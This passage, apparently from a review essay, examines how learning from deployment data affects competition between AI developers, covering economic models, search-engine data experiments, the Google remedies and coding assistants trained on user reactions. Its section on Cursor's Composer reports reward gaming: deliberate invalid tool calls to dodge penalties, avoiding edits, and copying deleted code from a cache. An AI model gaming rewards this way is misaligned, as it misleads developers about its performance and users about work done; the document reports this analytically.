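Safety constraints affect the two kinds of learning differently. A rule against keeping personal records prevents within-user learning but may still let the developer learn from anonymous, aggregated data. Delaying a release prevents both kinds of learning until the release, and in the meantime a rival learns the habits of people who might otherwise have become the developer's customers.

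When products learn in both ways, people's choices depend on what they expect others to choose. Someone who expects to become attached to a product wants the one that other people's data will improve most. A constrained developer could then lose simply because people expect it to lose. The same problem arises when a product improves while people are using it, as online reinforcement learning makes possible. Still, Hagiu and Wright (2021) judge in a shorter article, *Data-enabled learning*, that data usually produce weaker lock-in than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network, where each new subscriber directly makes the service more useful to the others.

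### Why rivals may refuse to pool their data

Prüfer and Schottmüller present data sharing as a remedy for market tipping. Hagiu and Wright are less sure, because an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to charge low prices now to win customers. Consumers may lose more from the higher prices than they later gain from the better product. The published version, Hagiu and Wright (2023), also examines privacy policy and acquisitions of companies for their data.

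Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, ask when firms would share voluntarily. Two identical firms buy machines, such as robots, in each of two periods and never sell them. In the first period all machines have the same basic productivity. The firms then use the data from that period to improve the machines' software, so productivity in the second period is

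- η(own machines) if each firm keeps its data to itself
- η(own machines + rival's machines) if the firms pool their data

where η is a learning curve that rises with the number of machines deployed in the first period, but more and more slowly and never beyond some limit.

If the price of the machines' output is fixed, pooling data makes both fleets more productive without taking anything from either firm, so total welfare rises. The firms still deploy fewer machines in the first period than a planner running both firms would, because neither counts the benefit its data bring to the other.

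Pooling can lead to more or less early deployment than separate learning. Higher productivity in the second period makes machines more worth owning, but each firm's own data add less because its rival's data have already moved it partway along the curve. Firms deploy more under pooling if the curve is still nearly as steep at twice the data, but if it has flattened, they deploy less and rely on each other's data.

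Competition complicates the case for pooling. Once the firms sell to the same customers, higher productivity means more output and a lower price. Take a simplified version in which neither firm can add machines in the second period and running them costs nothing. Each firm produces 4 units with its own data and 5 with pooled data:

| Price | Data | Total output | Price per unit | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
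| 20 − total output | Separate | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| 20 − total output | Pooled | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 16 − total output | Separate | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 16 − total output | Pooled | 10 | 6 | 60 |

Pooling is profitable for the firms in the larger market, but in the smaller one it lowers their combined profit by 4, so they refuse. Firms gain from pooling if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1% over the relevant range of output, and lose if it raises them by less. In Tong and Manea's numerical results, the gain from pooling rises slightly with the number of firms when buyers are very sensitive to price and shrinks gradually in a maturing market. In their case where extra output makes the price collapse, firms lose from pooling however many there are.

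Tong and Manea's conclusion that blanket rules requiring firms to share data are misplaced seems too quick. In the smaller market above, sharing loses the firms 4 but gains consumers 18, measured as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The firms' refusal is therefore bad for society, at least in this simple case. Tong and Manea leave open whether pooling raises total welfare once firms can also adjust their fleets.

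Their most useful point for the flywheel debate is that how long the gains from data persist matters as well as how steep they are at first. Suppose warehouse robots go from a productivity of 1 to 5 with one firm's data, but only to 5.1 with two firms' data, while kitchen robots go from 1 to 2 and then to 3. Warehouse robots learn faster at first, but a firm that shares its warehouse data raises its rival's productivity by only 2%, compared with 50% for kitchen data. By the same reasoning, a constraint that halved a developer's data would matter much more for kitchen robots.

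The two firms in the model are identical, so its results don't directly show what happens between a permissive and a constrained developer. Presumably the permissive one would be less willing to pool data, since it would contribute more than it received. Tong and Manea suggest extending the model to unequal firms but have not done so.

### Models in which firms choose how safe to be

In all the models so far, firms choose prices, investment or output, but not safety. In a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers choose their level of safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises the mechanism. A company that spends less on safety develops its system faster and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their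 own safety spending. Each developer in the 2016 model chooses only once, so the model does not account for data that accumulate through use.

Askell and colleagues offer an argument rather than a new formal model. They see safety as a collective action problem in which every company may prefer that all are careful, but still gain from being less careful itself. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot from joint caution and lose a lot from joint carelessness. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one. A strong data flywheel would undermine these last two conditions, because it could turn a temporary loss or gain into a lasting one.

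Being first is not necessarily an advantage. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait for clearer regulation, and some scholars argue that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. In a race with no finish line, the leader also has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A flywheel could therefore reward a developer for being permissive and later allow it to be more careful, though nothing would force it to be.

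#### Competition that raises safety spending

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a language model and several rival firms that build products with it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents like bad legal advice cost these firms money through fines or damaged reputations. Both the provider and the firms can buy safety training data, which lowers these costs along the same kind of curve that describes training error, falling toward a floor.

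A firm that lowers its costs in this way also takes business from its rivals. The firm gains, but its rivals' losses mostly cancel out that gain for the industry as a whole, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's formulas, if the provider does not already supply enough safety data, two firms buy about 25% more than the industry optimum and five firms about 90% more. These figures assume a steepness β of 0.3 and moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from zero to one).

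The provider may underinvest, because it negotiates its fees with each firm separately and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Stronger competition can also reduce total investment, since firms with lower profits gain less from each improvement.

Tsoy's model is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always erodes safety, but its assumptions favour safety. Firms bear the cost of accidents, extra safety data never make a firm's model less useful, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks. Firms also buy their safety data instead of gathering them from users, so a firm that sells more does not learn more.

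#### Racing under a shared risk of disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models catastrophic risk from two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its capabilities, at a speed between zero and one. Safety, which includes both research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until such a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

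The outcome depends on h, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, restraint can persist but all-out racing cannot.

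With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At low risk, a firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but a firm that slows down while its rival races loses its lead and gains only a brief period of safety. At high risk, a leader gains from pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

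The range in which expectations determine the outcome is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with how much each firm's progress harms the other. A strong flywheel would presumably increase that harm. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Prompt deployment therefore makes restraint easier to monitor, but it also starts the collection of user data sooner.

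In this model, a firm's capability comes only from the speed it chooses, so a leader that pauses makes no progress and a follower at full speed catches up. With a data flywheel, a leader could pause its research but keep selling its existing product and gathering data, which would give the follower less chance of catching up.

No published model appears to fully combine learning from deployment with a choice about safety. The closest is probably Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model of premature deployment, but it does not include a stock of data that grows with use.

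### Faster learning against the risk of a halt

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of what such a model would have to weigh. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A permissive firm gathers 2 units of data a year, and from the second year on it faces a 30% risk each year that an accident or a ban will halt it permanently. A constrained firm gathers 1 unit a year and faces a 5% risk. If a firm gathers d units a year and its yearly risk is h, its expected total after T years is

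expected data = d × (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

| Years | Permissive firm | Constrained firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| No limit | 6.7 | 20.0 |

The permissive firm is ahead for the first seven years and behind from the eighth. Over ten years, it would need a yearly risk of a halt below about 23% to come out ahead. That is a high risk for a company, so if permissiveness doubled a firm's data, a moderate increase in the risk would not cancel the advantage within a decade.

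The constrained firm also has to survive until the eighth year. If its fixed costs are high and customers prefer the product with more data behind it, it may leave the market before it benefits from its caution, as the lagging firm can in Cabral and Riordan's model with exit. Investors who lose patience after five years would see only that the permissive firm had gathered more data.

The result depends heavily on halts being permanent. If each halt lasts one year and the firm then resumes as before, the permissive firm's expected total after ten years is 15.7 units and the constrained firm's is 9.6. Self-driving car companies have experienced both permanent and temporary halts. A temporary ban would have to be long, or permanently drive away a large share of users, to offset a twofold difference in the rate of learning.

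The permissive firm's results also vary widely around the average. It has a 51% chance of halting before its third year, with at most 4 units of data, and only a 4% chance of operating through all ten years and gathering 20. The constrained firm has a 63% chance of operating for all ten years, but can gather at most 10 units. If twenty permissive firms took the same risk independently, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was still operating in the tenth year, with twice as much data as any constrained firm could gather. The market leader could then easily be a permissive firm, even though nearly all permissive firms had failed.

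## Web search: what click data is worth to a smaller rival

Search engines have run data flywheels for about 25 years, and economists have experimented on them. One group took data away from a small search engine and measured how much worse its results became. Another estimated how much a larger search engine would improve with Google's data. Google has about 90% of the world market. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, in which data can tip a market towards one dominant firm, would predict this, but a better algorithm or a better position on people's phones could also explain it.

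Google's early history doesn't settle how much click data is worth. Google originally ranked pages only by the links between them. It began using click records in 2001 and led the market by 2003, according to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025).

### How a click changes a ranking

A search engine relies on an index of web pages and a log of the pages people clicked after each query. If most people who typed a query chose the second result, the engine can move that result to the top. It can also use clicks from similar queries, so clicks on results for "Lady Gaga hits" help rank the results for "Lady Gaga best hits".

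The supplement to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* includes a worked example in which nobody has typed a certain query before, but three similar queries have led to clicks on four pages. The last column shows every count halved and rounded down.

| Page | Clicks after the three similar queries | Clicks left at half the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
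| B | 1, 5, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With all the data, the engine lists B first, then A, C and D. With half the data, it lists only A, then B.

Any search engine soon collects enough clicks to rank the results for a popular query. It may have almost no click data for a query that its users type once a week, and an engine with more users has an advantage for such queries.

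### Taking data away from Cliqz

Cliqz, a German browser and search engine, collected its users' queries and clicks anonymously. It was a more constrained developer than Google, although its constraint protected privacy rather than safety.

In April 2020 Cliqz ran 5,000 queries for Klein and colleagues, 1,000 from each of five groups ranked by popularity. It ran each query at twelve levels of click data, from 100% down to 0.1%, without changing its algorithm or index. The researchers also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. Assessors rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which engine had produced them. On average, four people rated each set.

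| Queries, by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Cliqz's ratings came close to Google's on the three more popular groups of queries but fell well behind on the other two, which Klein and colleagues call rare. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic. When the ratings are weighted by traffic, these queries account for more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two search engines.

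The 74% partly reflects how few people used Cliqz's software. Many queries that were rare in Cliqz's data would have appeared far more often in Google's.

These ratings alone can't show that data caused the gap, since Google might have a better algorithm for unusual queries. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing Cliqz with itself. The next table shows how far its ratings fell below their full-data level, as estimated by a regression that controls for differences between assessors and between queries.

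| Queries, by popularity | 50% of data | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.61 |
| Next 0.8% | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.97 |
| Next 4% | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.66 | −3.14 |
| Next 20% | −0.13 | −0.35 | −0.73 | −2.78 |
| Rarest 75% | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.93 | −2.79 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that results for the three more popular groups of queries level off at about 20% of Cliqz's data, while results for rare queries were still improving at 100%. The division is less sharp than that, because the middle group gained almost as much between 20% and 100% as the group below it. The last doubling of data still helped the rarest queries most, and those made up over half of the traffic.

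For both groups of rare queries, a tenfold increase in data had improved Cliqz's results by nearly as much as the gap that remained with Google. If another tenfold increase had helped as much, Cliqz would have needed roughly twelve times its data to catch up. This is a crude extrapolation, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could ever have matched Google.

They describe their estimates as conservative, because in reality an engine with less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm and noisier click counts. However, their rounding exaggerates the damage to rare queries. If Cliqz had had half as many users, roughly half of the pages with a single click would still have kept it, but the experiment deletes all of those clicks, as it does for pages C and D in the example. It isn't clear which error is larger.

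Cliqz's ratings fell partly because, with less data, it more often found nothing. It returned no results for 3% of the 493 queries with full data and for 51% with 1% of the data, and Klein and colleagues gave each empty page the lowest rating. When they exclude every query that returned nothing at any data level, Cliqz's deficit against Google on the rarest queries shrinks from 1.00 to 0.49, though the remaining queries are probably easier.

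The figures for 1% of data look like the minimum scale in Hagiu and Wright's S-shaped learning curves. A constraint that halved Cliqz's data would have made its results slightly worse, but one that cut the data to 1% would have made its product unusable.

The experiment doesn't show how much data Cliqz lost because of its privacy rules, since Cliqz was also a small latecomer. The company partly made up for having few users of its own with software that anonymously recorded people's searches and clicks on any search engine, including Google. From 2017, Mozilla installed this software with 1% of Firefox downloads in Germany. Cliqz was therefore learning from people's reactions to its rivals' results, a form of spillover that doesn't require the rivals' cooperation.

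There is some direct evidence that limiting data use can do little harm to a larger search engine. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports that Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found no change in how often users clicked when Yahoo and Microsoft cut how long they kept data on individuals to 90 days. But Klein and colleagues cite work on Yahoo's logs by Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, who found that personal information made the engine learn faster from additional searches.

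Cliqz announced that it was closing two days after the experiment.

### Giving Google's data to Bing

Microsoft's Bing is much smaller than Google but much larger than Cliqz was. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal logs to estimate how more data would affect it. They sampled 43,991 queries that did not appear in Bing's records for the previous year, and followed them for another year as searches accumulated.

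Allcott and colleagues measure quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. This rate can change for reasons unrelated to Bing's learning. For example, people who search for a news event on the first day may be more eager to read about it than those who search a week later. They therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing putting a different page at the top.

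The result was close to a logarithmic curve:

click-through rate ≈ a + b × log(previous searches for the query)

They estimate that the first 5,000 searches for a query raise its click-through rate by about 6 percentage points, and the next 5,000 by only about 0.6. With access to Google's data, Bing's average rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. By the same formula, a rule that deprived Bing of half its own data would instead lower the rate to about 22.9%.

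If every search without a click on the top result counts as an error, this is a gain of under 1% per doubling, far below the 20% for aircraft factories and memory chips. The comparison slightly understates the value of data, because many people find what they need without clicking, or want a lower result. More data can't remove those "errors", so the gain on the rest must be larger.

#### Whether users follow quality

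A flywheel also depends on users switching to the better product. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they do in a field experiment with 2,354 US desktop users, tracking their searches through a browser extension.

When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Of those who switched, a third kept Bing when they could choose again without payment, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. People had been avoiding Bing partly because they had never tried it.

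Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people they had paid to switch. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the two halves of the loop in a simulation of the US desktop market that included only Google and Bing. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. Removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would move about 15% of the market to Bing.

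In the simulation, when a policy change won Bing some users, feedback from their data enlarged the original shift by only about 1%. If a policy moved ten percentage points of the market, this flywheel would add roughly a tenth of a point.

Allcott and colleagues rightly call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the value of data from new queries only, and their estimate of how users respond to quality is imprecise. If users respond as strongly as the experiment allows, data sharing matters more, but still much less than removing the other obstacles. They studied desktop computers, not phones, and users might respond more to a lasting decline in quality than to two weeks of scrambled results. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation, so their ties are at least not all to one company.

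### Why the same data are worth more to Cliqz than to Bing

The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether Google's data would help a rival arises mostly because they measure different parts of the same curve. On a logarithmic curve, an engine's improvement depends on the factor by which its data grows. Adding Google's logs would multiply Bing's data several times over and Cliqz's by far more. Klein and colleagues' ratings fit this explanation. On both groups of rare queries, Bing was 0.24 points behind Google, while Cliqz was 0.78 points behind on one and one point behind on the other.

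As a search engine grows, it still gets rare queries, but they make up a smaller share of its traffic. On Bing, 38.7% of searches were for queries that people typed fewer than 100 times in a year. On Cliqz, rare queries made up nearly three-quarters of traffic. Users typed most of them about once a week, which would come to around 50 times a year.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Klein and colleagues found that data improve search results. Allcott and colleagues also examined whether better results would attract users, and found that most people would never notice the improvement because they don't use Bing.

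The real conflict between the two studies is over policy. Klein and colleagues call mandatory data sharing a necessary but not sufficient condition for competition in search. Their experiment shows that data would improve a small engine's results, but not that competition requires sharing. Allcott and colleagues find ways for Bing to double its share without receiving any of Google's data. Sharing may be necessary for a new entrant, which has to produce tolerable results for rare queries before users will stay long enough to appreciate it.

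A safety or privacy rule that removed half of a search engine's data would therefore do little harm to an engine the size of Bing. It would do moderate harm to one the size of Cliqz, mostly on the queries that engine already handled worst. Neither study supports the idea that a small lead in data inevitably grows into control of the market.

### Borrowing the market leader's suggestions

A small search engine can also gain indirect access to a larger one's data by paying for its query suggestions. Lei and colleagues worked with a large Chinese technology company that was new to search. The company suggested ways to complete users' queries as they typed, and it paid the country's leading search engine for extra suggestions to mix with its own. For 108 days in 2021, it withheld the leader's suggestions from a random half of more than 2.3 million users.

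Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The loss began at 8% to 9% and had fallen to around 4% by the last weeks. Lei and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this fall. For example, it wasn't due to users getting used to worse suggestions, because the loss also shrank among people new to the product. They favor the explanation that the company's system learned faster when users could click only on its own suggestions. The loss was also smaller for queries that the company's users had typed more often before, which supports this explanation.

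The borrowed suggestions therefore helped the company immediately but slowed its own learning. A constrained developer that relies on a rival's output could face the same trade-off. It might avoid this by training directly on that output, which the Chinese company's system was not set up to do, but contracts for using a rival's output often forbid such training.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, because the company received only finished suggestions. Its findings on user behavior match those of Allcott and colleagues. People who lost the better suggestions clicked on fewer suggestions but did not search any less.

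### What the courts have ordered Google to share

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, abusing its position by paying device makers such as Apple to make it the default search engine (Fortune, 2025). Buying exclusive access to users has little to do with accepting fewer safety constraints, but the remedy treats the data Google gathered from those users as part of its unfair advantage.

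The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 5 December, requires Google to share limited information from its web index and data on how users behave with "qualified competitors". The user data include the records underlying Glue, a log of how people interact with search results. FindLaw explains that Google must provide the data only a capped number of times, with privacy safeguards, and can keep the models it has built from them to itself. Competitors will therefore have to build their own models.

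AI companies can qualify as competitors under the judgment. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, a company must show that it will use the judgment's benefits to compete with Google in search or AI. Google must also supply qualified competitors with its search results for five years. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, competitors may not train large language models on those results, but they can show the results to users while training their models on other data.

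Google has appealed, and it asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements until the appeal is decided. In May 2026 he refused for the time being, because sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The government has also appealed, seeking to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the appeals court to overturn the finding of monopoly, which would remove the basis for the remedy. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the meantime they disagree about how to carry out the order, and Google complains that the enforcers' proposals go beyond what Mehta intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With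 Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

The European Commission has issued a similar order, which would require Google to share its search data with OpenAI and rival search engines. Google challenged the order in court in late September 2026 and asked for it to be suspended, arguing that it endangers users' privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The Commission replied that its safeguards protect personal data.

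Privacy safeguards could determine how much either order helps rivals. A rare query is more likely than a common one to identify the person who typed it, so a strict filter would remove rare queries first. Rivals would then receive mostly data on popular queries, and even Cliqz had nearly enough of that.

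## Coding assistants and chatbots trained on their users' reactions

The developer of a coding assistant or chatbot can use people's reactions to change what it writes, whereas a search engine can only reorder pages that other people wrote. Reactions to coding assistants are unusually clear because a programmer either keeps or discards a suggested edit. Chatbot users, by contrast, rarely comment on an answer they liked.

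### How Cursor trains on the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The feature runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains its model on users' responses to these suggestions.

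Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022 GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, used a separate filter that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the training of the model itself. In a simplified version of its reward, the model scores

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
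- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor could move this threshold by changing the rewards. For example, a reward of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would put it at 10%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

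The training repeats four steps:

1. The current model makes suggestions, with some randomness.
2. Cursor records which ones programmers accept.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that suggestions like the accepted ones become more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted model and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The method works properly only with reactions to the version of the model that Cursor is adjusting. Reactions go out of date once the model changes, so Cursor cannot stockpile them. An early start is therefore less valuable than a learning curve based on accumulated experience would suggest. A rival that arrived a year later with as many users would collect useful reactions just as fast, and Cursor would keep only the improvements it had already trained into its model.

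The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 old suggestions, they would now accept 25 of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 75 to 54. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly when to show nothing, which helps programmers but doesn't mean it got better at writing code.

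### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Cursor trains mostly on simulated tasks, but it also uses real sessions because it finds a programmer much harder to simulate than a computer.

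In an A/B test, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after training on users' reactions, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the model also responded 10.3% faster, which may by itself have improved users' mood. Jackson and colleagues do not report how much data produced the gains, so nobody outside Cursor can calculate how much each doubling of the data improves the model.

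A constraint can slow a loop this fast without removing any users. If a rule required a week of safety testing before each release, Cursor would go from as many as 33 updates a week to one. It could train on a larger batch each time, but the model would drift away from the version that users had reacted to, which makes training harder.

Composer also learned ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

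Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of cheating is harder to get away with with real users than in simulations, because people notice when their work isn't getting done. This holds for tricks that annoy users or show up in a statistic someone monitors, but a trick that users enjoyed would be much harder to spot.

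GitHub had similar trouble with Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. An early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its code with comments. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. Its newer model raised the number of characters kept by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, after training on code from nearly 10 million repositories and on synthetic exercises. In GitHub's account, users' behaviour serves mainly to test finished models. A developer can evidently get more suggestions accepted without a feedback loop as fast as Cursor's.

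### Where the rest of Composer's ability came from

Cursor did not build its later Composer models from nothing. Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, new methods and harder simulated tasks, of which it used 25 times as many. For one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. This needs no users. (It doesn't prevent gaming either. Composer once recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.)

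A rival with hardly any customers could therefore have started with the same model and generated similar tasks. Users' reactions may have given Composer an advantage over such a rival, but Cursor's published results suggest that any advantage was small.

In April 2026 Cursor announced a training partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The two began training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total computing power and their "combined data". In July, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that their first joint model was about to launch as a competitor to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* put the price at $60 billion.

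SpaceX may have paid part of that price for access to programmers' reactions, but it also got a fast-growing business and its staff. Cursor's motive is clearer. Its announcement of the deal (Cursor, 2026) emphasised that SpaceX's enormous supply of AI chips would let it build stronger models. Cursor was evidently short of computing power, even though it had one of the fastest data loops in the industry.

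### Whose code Cursor may train on

Cursor's users can switch on Privacy Mode, which bars the company from training on their code. With the mode off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and editing actions, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. An older version of Privacy Mode also prevented Cursor from storing any code. The newer one allows some storage to make features work, as Cursor explained in an email that a user posted in the forum thread *Sharing code in new privacy mode*.

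The sale to SpaceX made these promises harder to interpret. Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory said that data from users with Privacy Mode off could be used to improve Cursor's features but would never go to "third-party training". A company's new owner may not count as a third party. In August, Cursor switched on Origin, its code-hosting service, by default for paying customers without publishing any data terms for it (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*). After engineers noticed a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal AI agent, Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training (The Information, *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*). The investigation doesn't establish that any data leaked, but customers with valuable code may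 leave without waiting to find out.

OpenAI has also given notice that it will stop providing its models through Cursor because of the new owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it proposed a shutoff on 12 November, cited past breaches of contract by Musk's companies and said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models may now leave Cursor, which would then have fewer user reactions to train on. A reputation for ignoring limits can thus reduce the data a developer collects, although this dispute was about contracts rather than safety.

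Privacy Mode probably doesn't leave Tab short of data. Even if nine-tenths of Tab's requests came from people who had switched the mode on, Cursor could still learn from the other 40 million a day. The best evidence on how many examples a coding assistant needs comes from a much smaller product.

### Learning from the code that programmers finally write

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, on programmers' corrections. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. Another language model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, and filters remove errors, passwords and personal information. Unlike Cursor's accept-or-reject data, these corrections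 remain useful when the model changes, so an AI developer can accumulate them.

Over five months, the share of the AI's suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code that the AI wrote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. When Dong and colleagues gave the model to outside users, whose code and habits were different, those users accepted 37.6% of its suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without the corrections. The model had become better at completing code in general, but Dong and colleagues deliberately put little emphasis on standard coding tests, so it is unclear whether it could also solve harder problems.

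The main training set contained only 50,000 corrections. CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made 273 requests a day, or 2.7 million in total. The training set was thus less than 2% of the size of one day's requests, although many requests yield nothing usable. It also stayed the same size while Dong and colleagues improved how they extracted and filtered the corrections. Much of the five-month gain therefore came from those improvements.

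A separate experiment tested the effect of quantity by training the model on between 30,000 and 200,000 corrections to Python code. The model's suggestions came to resemble the right answers more closely as the data increased, with a few irregular results and no plateau. This shows that 30,000 corrections are too few to reach saturation, but the experiment covered fewer than three doublings of the data and measured similarity of text rather than whether programmers accepted the suggestions.

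Dong and colleagues believe that such data create a "strategic moat" because a widely used assistant is exposed to private business code that is missing from the internet, learns to handle it and attracts more professionals. But their own results from outside users weaken this argument. If what the model learned from Tencent's programmers also helped outside users with different projects, a rival's model could presumably learn much the same from its own users. The data would give a company a moat only if its users taught the model things that other companies' users couldn't.

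### What Meta got by training for hearts

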